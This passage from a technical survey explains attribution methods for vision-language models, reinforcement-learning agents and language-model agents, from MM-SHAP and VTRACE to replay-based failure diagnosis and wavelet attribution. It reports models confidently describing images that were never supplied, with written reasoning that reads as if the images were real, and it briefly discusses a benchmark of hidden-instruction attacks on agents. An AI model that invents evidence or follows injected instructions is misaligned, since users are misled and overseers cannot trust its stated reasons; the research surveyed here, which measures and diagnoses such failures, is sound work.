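In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argued that such tests can fail even when a model works perfectly. Suppose a model correctly reports that a photograph of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If the photograph is deleted, the model still reports a mismatch. Its accuracy hasn't changed, so by this test the image was unimportant.

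Their alternative, MM-SHAP, estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word and image patch, then adds up the absolute values within each modality:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

The image share is the remainder. The method cuts the image into more patches when the text is longer, to keep the two sums comparable. A typical caption and image have about 40 units in total, so the calculation needs about 80 masked inputs and takes between 2 and 15 seconds, depending on the model.

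The method takes absolute values to measure whether a modality is active, whatever the direction of its effect. As a result, opposing effects no longer cancel. If one word contributes 0.2 and two patches contribute 0.4 and −0.4, the image share is 80%, even though the patches' contributions sum to zero.

On a benchmark of captions with small deliberate errors, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. This contradicted the common belief that all such models lean towards the same modality. The follow-up, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), examined models that generate text. Text contributed more than the image in every model and task tested, though the image's contribution was larger when a model was writing an explanation than when it was answering.

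Later methods use shares as a component. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, masks the whole image, the whole text and both to calculate the two Shapley values exactly. It then uses the image share to put image and text token scores on a common scale. But a share cannot replace an interaction measure, since all three forgery models have a text share of 50%.

### A share is not a measure of correctness

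Parcalabescu and Frank found no correlation between text share and accuracy on the benchmark of altered captions, so a model can use an image heavily and still misread it. LXMERT preferred the correct caption 69% of the time on one counting test but only 43% on another, which was designed to catch a bias towards small numbers. Its text share was almost the same on both, at 47% and 46%. A version of ALBEF accepted almost every correct or incorrect caption as a match, yet its text share was about 63%.

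In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tested a signed score on nine vision-language models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo2. It measures how strongly the inputs pull a model towards the answer it would give from the text alone. If $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution over answers without the image, and $p_S$ its distribution when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the quantity to divide up is

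$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

A positive Shapley value means that a word or patch pulls the answer towards the text-only one, and a negative value means that it pulls the answer away. With $\bar\phi_T$ and $\bar\phi_I$ as the average values for text and image, the *language prior bias* is

$$\mathrm{LPB}=\bar\phi_T-\big[\ln(1+e^{-\bar\phi_I})-\ln 2\big]$$

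The bracket lowers the score when the image overrides the text-only answer, and has much less effect when the image agrees with it.

The main test used pictures that contradict common sense, such as bananas that aren't yellow. Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias to 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias than a randomly chosen correct one 83.5% of the time.

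Much of that success comes from the design of the benchmark. Each question has two possible answers, and the one suggested by the text alone is usually wrong, so moving away from it usually means moving towards the correct one. In a smaller check on Qwen3-VL-8B, the bias score detected errors about as well as a version that used the correct answers (0.991 against 0.990, where 1 is perfect). On two sets of more ordinary questions, error detection for the same model reached only 0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this drop because many errors on those questions have other causes. They also note that high bias is appropriate for some questions, such as what colour people associate with stop signs.

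They then trained eight of the models with a penalty on the bias score. Accuracy on the common-sense benchmark was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. This is evidence that the score measures something that training can change. But the benchmark rewards answers that differ from the text-only answer, so the gain may not carry over to questions where the text-only answer is right.

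### What happens when the image is missing

All these scores compare the model's behaviour with and without the image. Many models answer even when the image is missing, whereas a person would say that it was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images that didn't exist. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Four models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Their written reasoning described imaginary images in the same way as real ones, so readers couldn't tell from it whether an image had affected the answer.

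The effect of removing the image also depends on the prompt. Without the image, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was given only the original question. These scores are the baseline for estimating the image's contribution, so any estimate would also change with the prompt.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to training. The usual training data always pair a question with a relevant image, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one. They suggest that it then answers as if it had averaged over images $v$ that would be likely for the question $q$:

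$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

If so, deleting an image amounts to a kind of conditional sampling in which the model supplies the plausible replacements. They assumed the averaging in their argument and did not measure it.

They also trained models to decline when an image was blank or unrelated to the question. Unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, while accuracy on a separate benchmark with the proper images stayed within one point. After such training, deleting the image would often turn an answer into a refusal, so the image's measured contribution could rise sharply even though the model was no better at reading images.

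Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of removing image patches, using 100 questions and the model Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the average bias score for each.

| How the image patches were removed | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block the model's attention to them | −0.41 | +0.18 |
| Replace their internal vectors with a padding symbol's | −0.47 | +0.03 |
| Replace their internal vectors with the average | −0.66 | −0.15 |
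| Black pixels | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Grey pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 |
| Blurred pixels | −0.42 | +0.14 |

Wrong answers had a higher average score than correct ones with every method, and the methods ranked the questions in nearly the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.947 with attention blocking). But the average for wrong answers was positive with three methods and negative with the other three. The score can therefore help sort questions by risk, but a claim that text or image had more influence in a particular case may depend on how the researcher removed the image.

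### Scoring pairs of words and patches

To distinguish the joint model from the additive one, a method has to measure interactions directly. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, score every pair of an image patch $i$ and a word $j$. They take the interaction formula for the forgery models and apply it in many contexts, where a context $S$ is a set of other patches and words that remain visible:

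$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Here $d$ is the total number of patches and words. A positive $\Phi_{ij}$, called synergy, means that the pair contributes more together than separately. A negative value, called suppression, means that the two conflict or duplicate each other. For the joint forgery model, with one patch and one word, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 0.5, and $\Phi_{ji}$ is the other half of the interaction.

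MultiSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but it needs many of them. It estimates the sum from $K$ random contexts, and the work grows with $K$ times the number of patches times the number of words. That product is about 50,000 for 128 contexts, 49 patches and an eight-word question. One explanation took 70 seconds on a laptop for ViLT, a small model by current standards. The published algorithm also draws contexts uniformly from all possible sets, which favours those with about half the inputs visible. The formula instead gives every context size equal weight. Elsewhere, the paper describes sampling by size, which would correct this mismatch.

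Wang and Wang applied the method to question answering, caption matching and the diagnosis of rare diseases from photographs of faces. In a correct diagnosis of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the question interacted positively with the eyes and the area between the eyebrows, where the syndrome has visible signs. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, synergy made up 57% of the total interaction when the caption was correct and 47% when the caption was about a watermelon.

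The failure cases show that high synergy isn't a sign of a good answer. A model asked for the colour of a bottle top answered "orange" instead of "white", with 62% synergy, much of it involving colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Another correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, with only 41% synergy. In the question-answering tests, $v$ also refers to the predicted answer in the paper's text but to the correct answer in its definition. When the model is wrong, a positive interaction would support the wrong answer under the first reading and the right answer under the second.

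Averages over 500 examples were less informative. The synergy ratio was between 0.52 and 0.56 on all four datasets, close to the 0.5 expected if positive and negative interactions were equally strong. It was almost the same for general questions and rare diseases, although accuracy was 75% and 63% respectively. Wang and Wang don't report deleting the highest-scoring pairs to check whether the model relied on them, so the heatmaps are plausible but not proven faithful.

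*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reduces computation by scoring only pairs of features with high individual importance. This can miss strong interactions between individually unimportant features. Suppose a forgery model outputs 1 when exactly one of the two cues is present and 0 otherwise. For an application with both, each cue has a Shapley value of zero, but their interaction is −2.

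### How often do interactions matter?

InterSHAP treats each modality as a single unit and measures the share of a model's output behaviour that comes from interactions between modalities (*MSCR*, 2026). The joint forgery model would score 100% and the additive one 0%. Real models can score much closer to 0%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports shares of 5.8% on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, and 1.3% on MIMIC, a medical dataset. A training method meant to encourage interactions raised these only to 7.3% and 2.5%. On two smaller datasets, of 138 and 686 examples, the estimates varied too much to compare methods.

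Results differ for other models and tasks. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, divided the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what image and text both provide, what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what emerges only from their combination. They estimated these parts for 26 models by replacing one modality at a time with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the model's usual internal vectors. The combined part was large on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture. It was much smaller, and the text-only part was larger, on medical questions and on Reefknot, which also tests for invented visual details.

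*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found the same division across 20 models and six benchmarks. The text-only part exceeded 60% on medical questions, on Reefknot and on MMMU, a set of university-level problems. These figures describe whole datasets, so they can't explain a single answer, but they indicate where separate maps are most likely to mislead. POPE and Reefknot both test for errors about what a picture shows, yet they fall on opposite sides of the division, so the type of task alone doesn't reliably predict whether interactions matter.

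## Can attribution explain reasoning and action over many steps?

So far, each explanation has covered a single output, even when the input was a two-year series. Suppose the bank uses a model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it decides on a loan, or an *agent*, a system that takes actions. The agent might open the applicant's file, request a credit report, email the applicant about a missing payslip and then approve or refuse the loan. A refused applicant still wants to know why, but the reason may lie in a sentence the system wrote itself or in a request it sent ten steps earlier.

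| System | What there is to explain | What can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons in writing | A chain of generated words | Parts of the input and earlier generated words |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | A *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation | Features of the situation |
| Agent built on a language model | A *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run | Steps, messages and results from tools |

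Researchers have extended attribution to generated text and to policies, though with some drawbacks. The strongest evidence about trajectories comes from changing one step and rerunning the agent.

### From the answer back to the picture

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. An image patch can therefore affect the answer directly, or indirectly through a word in the reasoning. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, the deciding detail was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". A method that counted only direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up the influence along all paths raised it to 2nd.

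The paper's method, VTRACE, starts with a table $W$ of direct contributions. To fill in the entry for tokens $i$ and $j$, it takes the information that attention passes from $i$ to $j$ and measures how well this aligns with the whole update that attention makes to $j$. It first subtracts the average for $i$'s modality, because a component that all image patches share can't distinguish one patch from another. After scaling the table so that its largest entry is about 1, VTRACE adds up the paths of every length:

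$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\gamma^3\widehat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

Here $\widehat W^2$ covers all two-step paths, $\widehat W^3$ covers all three-step paths, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly longer paths count. The sum has finitely many terms because tokens influence only later tokens. Suppose a patch has a direct weight of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on the word "badge", and "badge" has a weight of 1 on the answer. With $\gamma=1$, the patch's total weight on the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, six times its direct weight.

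The researchers compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual-reasoning benchmarks, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B for the main tests. They used the deletion test, here with the probability of the original response as the output, and its reverse, insertion, which restores the highest-scoring tokens first. With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE's average insertion score was 7.1% higher than that of the best existing methods, and its deletion score 18.0% lower. The indirect paths account for most of its performance:

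| Version of VTRACE | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without putting image and text on one scale | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

The calculation is also fast. Explaining one stretch of the response took a median of 0.24 seconds. Explaining every generated token took only slightly longer, at 0.26 seconds, because both calculations use the same table.

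The test can't show how the model's reasoning would change, because it keeps the original response fixed and measures how probable that response remains as inputs are removed. The model doesn't write new reasoning, and each word still follows the original words before it. High scores therefore identify the inputs that support this particular text. They don't show what the model would have concluded without the cap, or whether it needed the sentence about the badge. VTRACE also discards negative contributions, so it can't show evidence that counted against the answer.

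Some indirect evidence suggests that the scores capture something useful. When the researchers used them to guide the training of a smaller model, it averaged 65.27 over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.99 after the same training without the scores. They tested only single images and left longer interactions by agents to future work.

### Three questions about a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue that "why did the agent do that?" mixes up three questions: which features of the situation led to the action (*behaviour*), which features helped the agent earn its reward (*outcomes*), and which features affect a forecast of that reward (*predictions*). Their framework, SVERL, answers each with Shapley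 values, but divides a different quantity among the features each time.

Let $C$ be the set of features that the agent can see in state $s$, and let $S$ be a state drawn according to how often the agent visits it. The three value functions are:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\big]$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G\mid \text{start in } s\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]$$

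Here $\pi(S,a)$ is the probability of action $a$, $G$ is the total future reward, and $\hat v$ is a forecast of $G$. The functions for behaviour and prediction use the conditional removal rule, averaging over the states that match the visible features. The outcome function uses a modified policy $\mu_C$, under which the agent must act on the visible features alone whenever it is in state $s$ and behaves as usual everywhere else. Only this function measures what happens when missing information changes the agent's actions.

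Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the next, it points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so its expected score is 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the journey.

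| Shapley values (direction, distance) | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Outcome: points earned | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Prediction: forecast of points | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

At the first junction, the sign determined the turn but made no difference to the result, so its outcome scores are zero. At the second, a car without access to either feature would turn at random and average 4 points. The sign raises the average to 9, and the two features share the difference. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the "10 miles" sign lowers the forecast from its average of 8.5 to 8.

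The car follows only the arrows, but the behaviour scores give distance half the credit because the conditional rule splits credit between features that carry the same information. Kernel SHAP's rule would give the full 0.5 to direction, but only by evaluating the policy on a sign that points right at 2 miles, which the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because it avoids such inputs, though their framework allows either rule.

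### Were earlier uses of Shapley values wrong?

Several groups had already applied SHAP to reinforcement learning, for tasks such as controlling traffic lights and docking ships. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) called these uses "incorrect or incomplete". They mainly objected to treating an explanation of an agent's forecast of its reward as an explanation of its performance.

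One counterexample is a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent earns 8, 8, 9 and 9 points from the four squares it can occupy, an average of 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces its predicted score to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn the same points whether or not it knew the row, so knowing the row contributes nothing to its performance.

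The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the forecast is the same for every position, and every square therefore scores zero. Yet if the opponent has two marks in a line, the player must see them to block the third square. SVERL's outcome explanation gives the two marked squares the highest scores.

Explaining the policy is more defensible than explaining the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the action mattered, as at the first junction. It can also give misleading results if SHAP averages the actions themselves, as it did in some studies. Averaging makes sense for a steering angle, but if 0 stands for left, 1 for brake and 2 for right, the average of left and right is "brake". SVERL avoids this problem by averaging the probabilities of actions.

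It is therefore fair to call some of the calculations "incorrect", but much of the problem is in how the results are interpreted. A Shapley value of −0.5 for the row is a correct answer to a question about forecasts. The 2025 paper also takes this view, and it treats many of the earlier methods as special cases of its own.

Even the people who invented a method can find a plausible explanation for incorrect scores. The 2023 paper accidentally swapped two features' scores in an example about a taxi, and gave a plausible account of why one feature mattered more than the other. The researchers later corrected the error and attributed their misreading to looking at only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

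Local scores also don't combine into an explanation of the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's behaviour scores for any one action always average to zero over the states the agent visits. Direction's score for turning right, for example, is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Prediction scores also average to zero, but outcome scores need not, and the average outcome score for direction is 1.25. The 2023 paper also proposed hiding a feature in every state at once to measure its importance for a whole run.

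### Making the calculation affordable

An exact Shapley calculation in SVERL uses $2^{|F|}$ values, each an average over all $|S|$ states, so the computation grows as $2^{|F|}\times|S|$. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each combination of a state and a feature subset defines a modified policy, and SVERL has to estimate that policy's expected reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to approximate these calculations.

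For behaviour, one network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some features hidden. As with other models trained on inputs with gaps, ideal training makes it reproduce the conditional rule, which is what SVERL needs. Another network, $\hat\phi$, then learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|v(C)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2$$

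with subsets $C$ drawn according to Kernel SHAP's weights. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally, so that the scores add up to the right total. For outcomes, a single additional network estimates the reward for all combinations of state and subset.

The researchers could check the results against exact values in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, though errors in one network made the next less accurate. They then explained behaviour in a version with 36 features and at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states, where an exact explanation would involve about $2\times10^{22}$ combinations of subset and state. Training took about 1.2 million updates for the network that handles hidden features and 0.7 million for the one that outputs Shapley values, about the same as for a version with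 24 features.

Nobody can verify the scores in the larger games. The low training error there shows that the Shapley network reproduces the other network's approximations, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to do without the other network, by replacing its estimate with the agent's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the visible features. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small game, this method halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact values.

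Both papers assume that a fixed list of features can describe each state and that the agent's experience shows which states are likely. These assumptions suit a board game, but a language-model agent's state includes a growing conversation and whatever the agent has changed in the outside world, so the agent may never be in the same state twice.

### Reading an agent's log

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of such agents should cover the whole trajectory instead of a single prediction. They used logs from two benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline and AssistantBench. In the first, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. In the second, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that required searching the web. Another language model, GPT-5, checked each log for violations of six criteria,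 including whether the agent chose suitable tools, recovered from errors and kept a consistent picture of the situation. GPT-5 was not given the outcome of the run.

On the airline tasks, inconsistent state tracking was the problem most strongly associated with failure. An agent with this problem might keep using a booking detail that is no longer correct. The judge flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Of the flagged runs, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the rest. The relative difference between those two success rates is the source of the claim in the paper's abstract that inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%".

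With 50 runs, the percentages allow only one set of counts:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for inconsistent state tracking | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9 | 73.5% |
| Total | 31 | 19 | 62% |

But the paper's summary of results lists 28 successes and 22 failures, a success rate of 56%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If three of the 31 successes were failures and the flags were right, the gap of 36 percentage points could be between 27 and 55. The result would still point in the same direction, but the sample is small. Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives p ≈ 0.03, or about 0.16 after a correction for comparing six criteria.

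The AssistantBench results are weaker. Only two of the 33 runs (6%) succeeded, although the paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 15 failed runs and in neither successful one, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe such errors as "hard blockers". If the 15 flags had been assigned to runs at random, there would have been a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

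The flags also may not identify causes. Difficult tasks may make agents both lose track and fail, in which case fixing the tracking might not help much. The judge may also have checked more closely for faults when a log showed signs that the run was going badly. On the airline tasks, runs flagged for incorrect use of tools succeeded more often than the others, at 70% against 57%. The researchers suggest that these agents were attempting more complex operations. This correlation doesn't show that misusing tools helps, and the link between state tracking and failure is also only a correlation.

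To compare log analysis with attribution, one study reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the flags, and applied SHAP to the regression. The highest average SHAP scores went to acting in line with the user's goal (0.473), state tracking (0.422) and correct use of tools (0.415). The study concludes that attribution can summarise many runs but can't locate what went wrong in a single run.

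This experiment can't support a conclusion about attribution in general, because it applied SHAP to a small regression on another model's assessments of the agent, rather than to the agent itself. The six flags carry no information about the order of events, so no method could have found the failing step from them, whereas the judge had the complete log. A fair test would apply attribution to the agent's own choice at a particular step, for example by measuring how each earlier message affects the probability of cancelling a booking. According to the paper, such step-level scores can be informative if they come with the options available to the agent and its state at the time.

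Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective and support mainly correlational conclusions. Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the disputed comparison, is to package every explanation with the evidence behind it, such as the arguments and results of tool calls, and with checks on its reliability. Unlike a ranking of input features, this package would show an auditor that the credit report listed one debt, that the bank agent's notes listed two, and that the refusal came after the notes.

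### When a log looks like an explanation

A complete log records what happened and in what order, but it doesn't show whether a recorded error affected the result. The agent's stated reasons don't establish this either, since models have reasoned about images that were missing.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily labels on logs can mislead. They examined a safety benchmark in which attackers try to trick agents with hidden instructions, and labelled how the instructions had reached the agent. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of all the labelled tasks used that route. The high share therefore reflects the benchmark's design and is not evidence that agents trust such replies too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio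 was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should change it and let the agent continue. The change might repair an error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or keep the words but present them as coming from another source. In an experiment they cite, researchers made the last kind of change, taking a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presenting the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An attribution that scored only the words would miss this effect, because the words were the same.

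### Changing one step and running the agent again

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) lists such interventions as one of four ways to find the cause of a failure. The other three are to look for patterns that separate failed from successful runs, ask a language model to read the log, or train a model for the task. *CausalFlow* (2026), one of several intervention methods to appear that year, replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and looks for the smallest change that makes the run succeed.

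*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how changing a step shifts the probabilities of different outcomes, and uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that work together. Here the steps take the place of the loan applicant's debt and credit history. In a simulated agent whose outcome depended on two of three steps, the method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45, and the other about zero. Their total effect was 0.91. So far Shah has validated the method only on simulations of this kind, where the right answer is known.

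Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test whether language models can diagnose failures. Earlier benchmarks compared a model's diagnosis with a label from a person or another model. On some of these, simply naming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time. In ReplayRCA, the diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the situation before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

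$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once after its original action, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Without the placebo, it would get credit for successes that came from simply trying again.

The test used 62 failures in a simulated online shop, where an agent might overlook a memo that changes which refunds are due. The runs had 66 steps on average. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, and there were five failures that no model could repair. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Requiring one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so this shortcut, which works on older benchmarks,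 does not work here.

A successful repair shows that the new action changed the result, which a label on a log can't show. But it doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake. If an agent misreads the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, making it reread the policy at step 39 could repair the run, although nothing went wrong there. Canale and Soulis accept this and describe their score as measuring effective intervention, which is narrower than finding the root cause.

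Replays can also create situations that could not have arisen naturally, which is a form of the off-manifold problem. Suppose the bank's agent has already emailed a refusal, and a researcher deletes the mistake that led to it from the agent's history. The agent then continues with a correct history, but the refusal has still gone out. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting before the mistake or changing the history and the world together. Similarly, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

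It is easy to miss something when restoring the earlier situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then compared runs from the restored copies with the original run. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 diverged. The saved copies left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it as well removed every divergence. Runs from five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only those runs would not have revealed the fault.

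The divergences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but their effect on a real language-model agent is unknown. ReplayRCA reduces the risk of divergence by using an environment without randomness and checking that the replay reproduces every earlier observation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement with the original run reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

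A bank can't always replay a decision, because it may not have a copy of the credit bureau's database and can't unsend an email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that uses only logs if someone has validated it on a representative set of runs where interventions established the cause.

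## Can a change of representation let one method cover many signals?

A single sample from a sound recording or one pixel of a brain scan usually means nothing on its own, unlike a step in an agent's run, such as requesting a credit report. Some researchers therefore keep the attribution method but first transform the signal into coordinates that separate its meaningful parts, such as pitches or textures, and score those parts instead. The same transforms work on sound, images and three-dimensional scans, so one procedure might cover all of them.

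Suppose the bank's model reads four monthly account balances, in hundreds of euros, and measures how far they fell from the first two months to the last two: $f=(x_1+x_2)-(x_3+x_4)$. For balances of 9, 7, 3 and 5, the output is 8. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the months scores of 9, 7, −3 and −5. These add up to 8, but the reader has to work out that the model measures a fall. The same balances are also a sum of four patterns:

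$$(9,7,3,5)=6\,(1,1,1,1)+2\,(1,1,-1,-1)+1\,(1,-1,0,0)-1\,(0,0,1,-1)$$

The first coefficient, 6, is the average. The second, 2, measures the fall between the halves, and the last two measure changes within each half. The model's output is always four times the second coefficient, so that coefficient gets a score of 8 and the others get zero.

### A tone in two sets of coordinates

A *Fourier transform* rewrites a signal as a sum of steady waves, much as a musician might list the notes in a chord. For a signal with $N$ samples, the coefficient of the wave that completes $k$ cycles is

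$$z_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi jkn/N}$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. Each $z_k$ is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. The inverse transform adds the waves together and returns the original samples exactly.

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small classifier by hand so that they knew how it worked. It separates tones of about 1 Hz from tones of about 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. The classifier then sets negative values in each filter's output to zero and averages over all time points. If a tone has amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies it by $b$, the average is $ab/\pi$.

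Suppose a 4 Hz tone of amplitude 1, recorded in 1,000 samples, goes through an ideal filter that leaves it unchanged. The output is $1/\pi$, or 0.318. With silence as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each time point a score of about $|x_n|/2000$.

| | Scores for time points | Scores for frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single score | 0.0005 | 0.318 |
| Its share of the output | 0.16% | 100% |
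| Where the largest scores fall | Every crest and trough | 4 Hz |
| If the tone starts slightly later | The pattern shifts | No change |

Both sets of scores are correct and add up to 0.318. But a 5 Hz tone would produce the same pattern over time with the crests slightly closer together, so a reader would have to measure the spacing to learn what the classifier had detected.

The choice of representation can determine whether a developer notices a fault. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) placed a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of a trained network. The two cancel out, so the predictions stay the same, but an attribution method can score the frequencies between them. They also trained a model to recognise spoken digits after adding background noise to every "zero". The model learned the shortcut and labelled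 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The time scores showed this only as some importance in the silence before and after the word, while the frequency scores showed importance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

### Wavelets and the Wavelet Attribution Method

A Fourier coefficient describes a whole recording, so it can't show when a sound occurred. The wavelet transform instead uses a short wave, called a *wavelet*, which it shifts to different places and stretches to different widths. Each wavelet coefficient measures how strongly the signal varies at one place and one scale. The four patterns in the balance example come from the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind. In a photograph, fine-scale coefficients describe texture and coarse ones describe outlines, with separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

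Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, used these coefficients as the units of the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. An earlier method, described in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), masked wavelet coefficients of images and needed only the model's outputs. WAM uses gradients instead. It first computes the wavelet transform $z=\mathcal W(x)$. It then measures how the score for class $c$ responds to each coefficient when the inverse transform turns the coefficients back into a signal:

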